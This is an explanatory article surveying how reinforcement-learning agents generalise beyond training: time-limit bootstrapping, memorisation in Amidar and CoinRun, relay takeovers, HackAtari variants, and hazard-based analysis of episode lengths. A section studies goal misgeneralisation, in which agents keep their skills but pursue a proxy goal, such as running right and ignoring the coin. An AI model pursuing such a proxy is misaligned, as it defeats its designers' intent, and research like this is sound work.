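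A third task had no terminal state. The agent steered a ball to push a cube to a target, which moved each time the cube reached it. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

The correction also helps agents that learn from a store of past experience. The state in which a stored time-out occurred depends on how the agent behaved then, and an improved agent may be in a different state when time runs out. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, standard Q-learning got much worse as the store grew, but with bootstrapping at the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

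In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the idea with a different algorithm, TD3, in the PyBullet physics simulator, averaging each experiment over ten runs. The "infinite bootstrap" trick brought significant improvements, especially for two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the 1,000-step limit more readily, as one would expect if the benefit comes from correcting targets at the limit. They also complained that researchers often overlooked the trick or failed to document it.

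Researchers now treat the correction as routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as "standard off-policy practice", meaning standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

Time limits can still be awkward to handle correctly in code. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained walking robots in 8,192 simulations at once. When an episode times out, the simulator resets the robot and by default returns the first state of the new episode. An algorithm that bootstraps from this state uses the value of a fresh start instead of the value of the state the robot had reached. Sabatini and colleagues changed the software to save the state just before the reset, rather than its estimated value, which would go out of date as the agent learned. With this and several other changes,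 SAC matched PPO on all the robots they tested. They introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from this result how much the time-limit correction contributed.

Frequent restarts help the agent explore, so removing them to avoid the problem can make learning worse. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a simulated arm to reach a series of targets, either returning the arm to its starting position every 50 steps or never doing so. Without the resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often sat still or got stuck at the limit of its joint. Partial-episode bootstrapping keeps the restarts without teaching the agent to expect no further reward after each one.

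### Failures that build up slowly

Bootstrapping at the limit works only if the agent's estimate for the last state is sound. In a constructed example of how it can go wrong, a cart balances its pole perfectly but drifts 0.004 units to the right at every step. It starts at the centre of a track whose edge is at 2.4, so it leaves the track at step 2.4/0.004 = 600.

| Test length | What happens | Success rate | Return at 1 point per step |
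|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | The cart finishes at 2.0 | 100% | 500 |
| 1,000 steps | The cart leaves the track at step 600 | 0% | 600 |

The policy is the same in both tests. Its return even rises in the longer one, because the cart has another 100 steps to earn points before it fails.

If training episodes also last 500 steps, nothing in training discourages the drift. The cart never gets past 2.0, so no update lowers the value of the positions beyond it. Partial-episode bootstrapping doesn't help either, since the agent values the position at 2.0 as if it could keep balancing as before. Longer training episodes or more varied starting positions would expose the problem. If the cart started anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, 30% of episodes would start to the right of 0.4, close enough to the edge for the cart to leave the track within 500 steps. Pardo and colleagues also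 recommend varying the starting states, because short episodes from a fixed start may never cover the states whose values the agent needs.

Wan and colleagues observed drift while training Swimmer, a snake-like robot, without resets. The angle of its front tip had no limit, and within a million steps it went from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns. A full turn makes no physical difference to the robot, but its neural network kept receiving numbers outside the range it had learned from.

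They then converted all the angles to the range from −π to π, which left the physics unchanged. Performance improved by 347% for TD3, 1,027% for SAC and 1,608% for DDPG. Random resets had also helped, partly by returning the robot to familiar angles. But a policy trained with resets could still reach unfamiliar angles in a long enough test, so converting the angles is the more complete fix.

### From near goals to far ones

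Some agents need more steps in a test because their goal is further away. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) studied when agents that receive a goal as part of their input can reach distant goals after practising only on near ones. They define a policy as generalising over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs of start and goal less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for every pair. The distance reflects how long the journey takes, and it can be different on the return trip.

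Their main result relies on a property called planning invariance. A policy has this property if it chooses the same action whether its input is the final goal or a waypoint on the best route there. Suppose such an agent can reach any goal up to 10 steps away. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint within 10 steps, which the agent can already reach, so it can reach the goal too. By the same reasoning, it can reach goals 40 and 80 steps away.

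The proof needs several conditions:

- The agent must already act optimally for all near goals, from every possible starting state.
- The best routes must not pass through states outside the set it has mastered.
- The agent must choose actions that minimise a distance d obeying the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), which means that a detour through a waypoint w can never be shorter than the direct distance from s to g.

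Myers and colleagues also prove that a policy without planning invariance can be optimal for every goal up to H steps away and still choose wrongly for a goal H + 1 steps away. But planning invariance isn't enough on its own. A random policy has it, because it ignores both goals and waypoints, but it can't reliably reach even the near goals.

In practice, an agent's success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction it retains η. If η is 0.8 and the agent always reaches goals 10 metres away, it will reach 80% of those at 20 metres, 64% at 40 metres and 33% at 320 metres. They point out that if η is at least 0.5, the sum of its success rates over all distances has no upper bound. But the chance of reaching a particular distant goal still shrinks with every doubling.

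Their first experiment used a maze and 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of start-goal pairs appeared together in any walk. An agent that estimated distances directly from the walks did worse on distant pairs than on near ones. When the researchers repeatedly shortened those estimates by checking for quicker routes through waypoints, the agent succeeded nearly as often on distant pairs as on near ones.

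When neural networks replaced the table of distances, CMD-1, a method whose design enforces the triangle inequality, had an η of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for methods that measured straight-line distance between learned representations.

They also trained a four-legged robot on goals no more than 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. The learning algorithm and the network design both affected how well it performed, and no method generalised perfectly. CMD-1 also retained more success than a standard design in an ant maze and with a humanoid robot. The experiments support the link between planning invariance and reaching distant goals, although real policies only approximately satisfy the proof's conditions.

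Training on distant goals can make an agent worse at reaching near ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, separated three lengths that most experiments mix together: the distance to goals in training, the distance to the goals the policy receives during a test, and the length of the whole test. A perfect planner broke each test task into subgoals a fixed distance apart, so the policy only had to reach the next one. They kept the test the same while moving the training goals further away.

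Policies that learned by imitating recorded actions got much worse as the training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning got worse by less, and how much depended on the algorithm. This happened because a distant goal gives little information about what to do now. For example, a robot can move three objects in up to six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so the arrangement alone doesn't show which object it picked up first. The trained networks did become less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, even when the goal was near. Zhou and colleagues then trained policies on distant goals while making them copy the sensitivities of a policy trained only on near goals, and performance improved significantly.

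Episode length in training sometimes makes no difference. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) trained policies on 13, 20, 30 or 49 years of a simulated bricklayer's career and tested them all on the full 49 years. All four scored within 0.001 of 0.523 on the final outcome measure, and their patterns of effort were almost the same. The paper attributes this to the first policy update, which had already fixed the pattern the agents would settle into. Identical scores can therefore mean either that the shorter training was sufficient or that the agents failed to use the extra years.

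### Agents that decide when to stop

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also have limits, usually on how many tokens (pieces of text) they may write or how many actions they may take. Unlike Hopper, they can end an episode themselves by giving an answer.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) explains how a token limit in training affects when a model stops. The model earns reward only for attempts that finish within the limit, so it learns to finish around that length. When a test allows more tokens, the model tends to stop too early to benefit from them. If it carries on, it has to continue from longer texts than any it produced in training. Raising the training limit takes a lot of compute, and a test may still contain a problem that needs more tokens than the new limit.

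*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports the same behavior in an agent that carries out tasks on websites. After training with a short limit on actions, it often stopped too early in tests that allowed many more. Agents trained with a limit of 20 actions learned more slowly, because it was harder to tell which of their many actions led to success. They did better on complex sites that required exploration, but the difference was minimal on simpler ones. The paper's remedy is to change the limit during training.

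The design of the agent's input can help too. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent for at most 32 rounds and reports that it can run for far more. The agent works from a state that stays the same size however many rounds have passed, so a late round can look much like an early one. The paper adds that the states must remain similar to those seen in training. A constant size does not guarantee this, because the contents can still become unlike anything in the first 32 rounds.

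## Unfamiliar starting states, layouts and rules

A test can keep the training time limit and still differ in where an episode starts, how the level is laid out or how the game works. There are three common explanations for a collapse after such a change:

- The agent memorised a narrow set of trajectories, a trajectory being the sequence of states and actions in one run. It does well while a run resembles its practice runs and has no useful response to anything else.
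- The agent relies on a cue that only happened to predict success in training. A self-driving car that stays on the road by following the vehicle ahead will do well until that vehicle turns into a driveway.
- One error takes the agent into states it never saw in training, where it makes further errors.

A small error rate can cause a large loss when one error leads to more. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 100-step episode. If it always recovers immediately, it spends an average of one step off course. If it never recovers, it spends an average of 37. With a 10% error rate, the averages are 10 and 91 steps.

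The explanations can also apply to the same failure. An agent that has memorised a single route cannot return to it after a mistake. The racing drone that cleared an extra gate, became unstable and crashed may have had both problems.

### One filled line in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN agent on their own editable version of Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player runs along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one. Touching any of five enemies ends the episode. When the researchers filled in one segment before play began, the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward, even though it started slightly closer to finishing the level.

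In training, the agent always started in the same place, the enemies followed a fixed timetable and the game had no randomness. Apart from the agent's own exploratory moves, every episode could unfold the same way, so the agent could score as well by memorising a sequence of moves as by learning a more general skill.

Witty and colleagues sort states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches when it plays normally. Off-policy states can occur in the ordinary game, but only if the agent plays differently. The researchers produced these by letting a person or another agent play first, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. Unreachable states are valid positions that can't occur from the usual start, such as a board with a segment filled in before the player moves. Unreachable states are a stricter test than off-policy states, some of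 which the agent may have visited while exploring during training.

Episodes were consistently shorter in the unreachable states. The agent did worst when the researchers filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. In both cases it mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment.

To check whether the altered boards were simply harder, the researchers trained a separate agent on each kind of change. The agent trained with segments filled in scored 77% of what the original agent scored in the original game, and the one trained with random starting positions scored 90%, so good scores were possible in both settings. The check is less useful for a third change, which removed one to four enemies. The agent trained on that change scored only 14%, even though fewer enemies should make survival easier. It may have trained badly, in which case its score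 is weak evidence of what a good agent could achieve.

The agent's value estimates were roughly right in the ordinary game but too high in both the off-policy and the unreachable states, so they didn't reveal the problem. The overestimates were largest where the agent earned least.

Varying the training by starting each episode with 50 random actions almost doubled the agent's reward on the altered boards and after human play. Reward rose even with changes that random actions could never produce, such as missing enemies. But the agent had been earning only a tenth of its usual reward in these settings, so most of the loss remained. Training for longer slightly reduced performance in the altered settings, even as the ordinary score kept improving.

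### Taking over from a stranger

One objection to unusual starting states is that some may be hopeless. If a robot starts in mid-fall, no policy may be able to save it. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, avoided this problem by having one agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run:

1. An independently trained agent, the "stranger", controls a simulated robot for 200 runs. The researchers keep the 100 runs with the highest returns.
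2. They take five states from each of these runs, early enough to leave at least 500 more steps.
3. The agent under test starts from each state and passes if it keeps the robot going for 500 steps.

They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots. The table gives failure rates when the stranger and the tested agent used the same algorithm and differed only in random seed. The "own states" columns show how often agents failed when they continued from their own runs.

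| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, strangers' states | SAC, own states | SAC, strangers' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Ant's low failure rates probably reflect its body more than the quality of its policies. It has four legs and is hard to knock over, so an agent can take over clumsily and still pass. Results also varied widely between agents. For example, SAC's 38.0% failure rate on Humanoid has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points.

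Lan and colleagues watched the robots to see what went wrong and found that each Humanoid agent held its upper body in its own fixed posture and kept its balance in its own way. An agent that took over from another had to shift into its own posture without falling. When the researchers mapped the states that six agents visited, the regions hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. Agents trained with versions of PPO meant to withstand small errors in observations still failed on 77% of one another's Humanoid states, so tolerating such errors doesn't prepare an agent for a very different posture.

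Most failures happened quickly. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents on Humanoid, they had failed in 21% of cases after 50 steps, 31% after 100 and 38% after 500. The robot could fall this quickly because early errors compound or because the agent has no useful response to the new posture, and the timing doesn't show which happened.

The simulator stops a Humanoid run as soon as the robot's height leaves a set range, even if the robot might have recovered, so counting every stop as a failure could have exaggerated the problem. The researchers therefore let runs continue past that point and counted a failure only when the return over 500 steps was low. A normal return was about 2,828.

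| Stranger's algorithm | SAC failures, simulator's rule | Return below 500 | Return below 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| TD3 | 33.6% | 21.6% | 24.1% |
| PPO | 48.8% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| SA-PPO, trained against observation errors | 83.8% | 81.8% | 83.0% |

The simulator's rule may therefore account for up to 12 percentage points of the failure rate, but most of the failures still occur without it. The choice of threshold makes little difference because few runs had returns between 500 and 1,500.

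SAC's value estimates were some indication of whether the agent would fail, unlike the DQN agent's estimates in Amidar. On Humanoid, SAC's estimates averaged about 590 in states the agent had reached itself. In states reached by other SAC agents, they averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed.

Lan and colleagues used this signal to choose starting states for training. Their method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, saves promising states from the agent's earlier runs and starts about 90% of training episodes from them. For each of these episodes, it draws five saved states, picks the one with the lowest value estimate and lets the agent play for 100 steps. SAC's failure rate when started from other SAC agents' Humanoid states fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no loss in ordinary tests and no extra training steps. From the SA-PPO agents' states, it fell from 83.8% to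 25.2%.

Keeping all past experience in memory, without the new starting points, only reduced the failure rate to 34.1%. So the agent seems to need practice from varied, unfamiliar positions. When training episodes started from the states of a single other agent, the failure rate rose to 55.7%. With 16 other agents, it fell to 13.2%, but this required training all 16 first.

### How many levels are enough

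A new layout, like a new starting state, can expose memorisation. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which introduced the game CoinRun in 2018, gave an early measurement of how many training layouts an agent needs. In CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far end of a computer-generated level, and only the coin gives a reward. An episode ends when the agent dies, reaches the coin or has taken 1,000 steps.

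OpenAI trained eight agents, each on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level every episode, about 2 million in all. After 256 million training steps, OpenAI tested every agent on levels it had never seen. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, and even the agent with 16,000 overfitted somewhat. That is less surprising given that 2 million episodes spread over 16,000 levels repeat each one about 125 times, which gives the agent plenty of opportunity to learn each level's particular obstacles.

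The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the game and the network. In a maze game, a sizeable gap between training and test scores remained even with 20,000 levels. In CoinRun, the network designed for the IMPALA algorithm generalised much better than a standard three-layer network, regardless of the number of training levels. OpenAI also compared ways to reduce overfitting with 500 training levels, and adding randomness to the environment helped most. Randomness makes it harder to succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of actions.

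Training and test levels from the same generator should be equally hard on average, but if the rules change between training and test, one set may be harder than the other.

### Making the game easier

Blüml and colleagues simplified Atari games so that a harder test could not explain a drop in score. For example, a player who has learned to cross a road full of moving cars should find it easier to cross when the cars are parked. If people do at least as well on the simplified game, it is probably not harder for anyone with the relevant skills. An agent that does much worse must then have relied on something other than those skills.

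In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work found that agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. Standard tools for showing which parts of the screen influence an agent did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues, from the same research group, therefore made a version in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. PPO's average score fell from 18 to −15, close to the −21 that a player gets for losing every point.

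HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory during play. The main experiment used 17 games and six agents that learn from pixels. The agents were DQN, three of its relatives (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which is designed for training across many machines. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and played 30 episodes of each version.

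The human scores came from an online study. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who completed it, removing those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15. The study covered 15 games, so each had only eight or nine players on average. The table shows some of the results, with the original score before the arrow and the modified score after it.

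| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent stays still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
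| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Some changes also alter how many points are available. In a modified version of Asterix, random play scored 2,063 instead of 219. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random score R from each agent's score M:

performance change = [(M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

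In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play falls from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85%. IMPALA's margin falls by 10%, while people's rises by 55%.

People did worse after some of the changes. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for a robbery. It is questionable whether this simplifies the game, but all the pixel-based agents tested on it scored zero. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost 37% by the formula above, compared with 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe path that didn't exist in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people also memorise to some extent.

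The human study supports the argument less firmly than the averages suggest. Everyone played the modified game last, so some of the improvement could come from an extra 15 minutes of practice. The 95% confidence intervals for the original and modified scores also overlap in nine of the 15 games, although comparing each person's two scores would be a more sensitive test. The evidence is clearest in games such as Freeway, Kangaroo and Seaquest, where the gains are large and the intervals don't overlap.

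The results also concern adaptation more than absolute skill. The people were beginners, and after the opponent became easier they still lost at Pong by an average of 12 points, while PPO lost by 15. The agent differed from the people in how much of its original ability disappeared.

Changing a game's colours tests something slightly different from parking a car. People have learned from experience that objects keep their function when their colour changes, but an agent trained on one colour scheme has had no evidence that colour is irrelevant. Its collapse in Breakout when the colours change shows that it depends on colour, but doesn't show that it failed to learn how the ball moves.

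### Agents that held up better

IMPALA was the best of the pixel-based agents. Its average score on the modified games stayed above that of expert human players, and it did slightly better in Freeway once the cars had stopped. But it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for its advantage, including the way it collects data from many machines and its smoother policy updates. Its network may also have helped, given OpenAI's results in CoinRun, but the comparison doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

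Another group of agents received information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had little effect on their scores. In Boxing, an ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its character turned red, while a PPO agent that saw only the outlines of objects as simple masks scored 96 with either colour. But the masks did not help when objects behaved differently. When the cars in Freeway stopped, the score of the PPO agent using masks fell from 33 to 0.

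SCoBots, which use decision trees to choose actions from object data, adapted best overall, with performance falling by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. More structured input can therefore remove some misleading cues, but an agent may still depend on others, such as the usual movement of traffic.

The same research group has since rebuilt many Atari games from scratch. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) explain in *JAXtari* that editing memory mostly let them switch things off, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo. They couldn't move Kangaroo's ladders because the ladders' positions aren't stored in the memory they could edit, but they can move them in the rebuilt version. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again tended to do worse on modified versions, and they rarely did better.

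This extends the earlier finding to more kinds of change, but not all of them make the game easier. For example, the new system can turn a bonus into a penalty. An agent that gets no practice with the new rule can't learn that the bonus now subtracts points, so a lower score after such a change wouldn't show a lack of skill.

### When skill survives but the goal is wrong

The DQN agent that stood still in Amidar had lost its ability to play. Other agents keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

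Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Training on more levels of the same kind would discourage memorisation but would not solve this problem, because running right works perfectly as long as every coin is at the far end. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, since an agent without them would simply fail, and another goal that correlates with reward in training but not in the test. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

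They found similar behaviour in three other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese moved.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

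Choosing the gem in the maze is less clearly an error than the other cases. Every goal in training was both yellow and a line, so the agent could not learn from the reward which property mattered. Its choice is wrong only if the designer intended it to seek lines.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed through lack of capability or through goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues separated the two in CoinRun by recording what happened in each episode. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end without getting the coin.

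An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the baseline is an estimate of how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

They also give a more general test that doesn't depend on naming the wrong goal in advance. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, represented by a reward function R. The other is that it was following some fixed rule d for choosing actions, with no goal behind it. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

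p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior probability of R, summed over possible goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior probability of d, summed over possible rules

When the agent earns little reward, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralisation if p_agent is higher on average than p_device. If p_device is higher, the behaviour doesn't look goal-directed, which suggests a capability failure.

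Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld, where any accessible square could be the goal. They compared policies designed to behave in clear ways. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour in the test | Pursuing a goal | Following a rule | Probability of goal-directed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
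| Repeats a memorised route, acts randomly elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified all three correctly, but these were easy cases. In a larger environment, listing the possible goals or assigning them sensible prior probabilities is hard, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Recording where agents go and how their episodes end is more realistic.

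For some games, HackAtari's scores alone don't show why an agent fails. Blüml and colleagues note that agents trained on Kangaroo favour killing enemies over rescuing the young kangaroo, which is the purpose of the game. When the enemies are removed, the agent can no longer earn points for killing them. A score of zero could then mean that the agent can't find its way around the level, or that it can still move well but has nothing left to pursue. A record of its movements would help distinguish between the two.

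An agent's value estimates may not reveal its goal either. PPO trains a policy alongside a separate value estimate, and in CoinRun the two depended on different cues. The estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases and kept going right, past the point where its estimated value was highest.

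### Which goal carries over

Several wrong goals may fit the same training equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated which one an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on only one goal, while the other 96 learned one goal and then trained on a second.

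The researchers then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that did not appear in training.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

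If object A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the more frequent choice in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

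Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line followed colour instead, but that experiment involved only one combination of objects. Brown and Young also found large differences between individual features, with crosses having the most influence and the colour black the least. We therefore can't safely assume that an agent will always follow shape or always follow colour.

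Agents trained on a second goal also still favoured features of the first, even when those features played no part in the second task. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent that trains on a red cross and then a red ring may favour red objects and have little preference for rings. Reversing the order of the goals can produce noticeably different preferences.

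An agent's final training setting is therefore not enough to predict what it will pursue elsewhere. Brown and Young built a simple model that tracks how much an agent values each feature during training. It predicted the agents' choices well from their training history, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. So far they have tested it only on small mazes with a few colours and shapes, where they could list every feature in advance.

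## What episode length measures

When Witty and colleagues altered the Amidar board, episodes became shorter because the agent died sooner. In a maze, though, shorter episodes would usually mean the agent was finding the exit faster. A long episode is also ambiguous, because it may come from a robot that stays on its feet or from one that wanders until time runs out.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *V-ICAL Bench*, dealt with this by recording how each episode ended as well as how long it lasted. They tested 19 AI models on 37 games and control tasks. Each model watches demonstration videos, then plays from images with no further training and a fixed budget of steps. For the four best models, which played 1,368 episodes in total, the researchers sorted every episode into one of three groups:

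- Early success: the model met the task's pass condition and the episode ended within the budget (26.8% of episodes).
- Early death: the episode ended in failure within the budget (36.7%).
- Budget reached: the episode used up all its steps (36.5%).

Games with almost the same average length turned out to have opposite results.

| Game | Mean steps | Early success | Early death | Budget reached |
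|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 10.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Procgen Leaper | 10.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MountainCar | 30.4 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Riverraid | 32.6 | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Pong | 50.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Average length is also a poor measure of which model is better. Seed-2.1-Pro, which had the highest pass rate at 58%, averaged 34.0 steps, and GPT-5.6-sol, which passed 51% of tasks, averaged 36.1. Their rates of early death were nearly equal, but Seed-2.1-Pro finished 32.7% of episodes with an early success, compared with 22.8% for GPT-5.6-sol.

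The "budget reached" group still mixes passes and failures. Of the 1,368 episodes, 744 passed, and only 366 of those were early successes, so the other 378 passes came from the 500 episodes that used the whole budget. Reaching the limit is the goal in a balancing task like CartPole, but in a maze it usually means the agent never found the way out.

The early-success label depends on whether the model met the pass condition, not on what stopped the episode. In FlappyBird, a model passes by clearing one pipe, but the episode continues until it has cleared three, so a bird that clears one pipe and hits the next counts as an early success. Step counts from different games aren't on the same scale, because one step in Leaper repeats the chosen action four times, while one step in CliffWalking carries it out once.

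### Survival curves and hazards

An average also hides when episodes end. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with patients' survival times, and their methods carry over directly. Let T be the step on which an episode ends. The survival curve gives the probability that an episode lasts more than t steps:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t) is the chance that an episode ends at step t, given that it has lasted until then. To get past step t, an episode has to get past every step before it, so

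S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Most evaluations stop each episode at some cap τ, so the average they report is the mean capped length. An episode takes its first step for certain, its second step with probability S(1), its third with probability S(2), and so on. Adding these up gives

mean capped length = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1)

If the hazard has the same value h at every step, S(t) is (1 − h)ᵗ and the sum becomes

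mean capped length = (1 − (1 − h)^τ) / h

Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.001 in its training setting and 0.01 in a test setting, and every ending is a failure. The agent is ten times as likely to fail at each step in the test setting as in training, but how much shorter its test episodes are on average depends on the cap on episode length.

| | Cap of 50 steps | Cap of 500 steps | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
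| Mean length in training | 48.8 | 394 | 1,000 |
| Mean length in the test | 39.5 | 99 | 100 |
| Share of training episodes that reach the cap | 95% | 61% | – |
| Share of test episodes that reach the cap | 61% | 0.7% | – |

Mean episode length falls by three-quarters with a cap of 500 but by only 19% with a cap of 50, which a reader could easily mistake for a mild loss. The drop is smaller with the shorter cap because most episodes in both settings reach it and count as 50, however much longer they would have lasted.

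The hazard still shows the tenfold change when episodes are short. In 1,000 episodes capped at 50 steps, the agent would fail about 49 times in training and 395 times in the test. Dividing failures by total steps gives about 0.001 in training (49/48,800) and 0.01 in the test (395/39,500). So if an evaluator can only run short episodes, failures per step is a much better measure to report than average length.

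This works only if there are enough failures to count. With 20 training episodes of up to 50 steps, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. No calculation can recover what happens after the cap, either. For example, the drifting cart described earlier has a hazard of zero until the step on which it leaves the track.

To compare hazards while allowing them to vary over an episode, researchers can fit a regression. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents whose episodes end when they first make a particular move, called CLAIM, or after 20 steps. Its model is

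log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + effects of the experimental conditions

where α(t) is a separate baseline for each step. The same model could include "test setting" as a condition. A rise in the hazard from 0.001 to 0.01 would appear as an effect of about 2.3, whatever the cap.

### What a falling hazard can mean

How the hazard changes over time can help explain why an agent fails. In the relay experiments by Lan and colleagues, where SAC agents took over a humanoid robot from one another, the failure rates given earlier imply a hazard of about 0.47% per step over the first 50 steps, 0.27% over the next 50 and 0.03% after that. This suggests that the takeover is the dangerous part, and that a robot that gets through it has settled into a familiar way of moving.

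But the hazard can fall in the pooled data even if it is constant within each episode. Suppose half the starting states are awkward and half are easy, with constant hazards of 5% and 0.1% per step. The overall hazard is 2.6% on the first step, 0.5% by step 51 and 0.1% by step 101. It falls because the awkward episodes end sooner, so the episodes still running are mostly those that were easy from the start.

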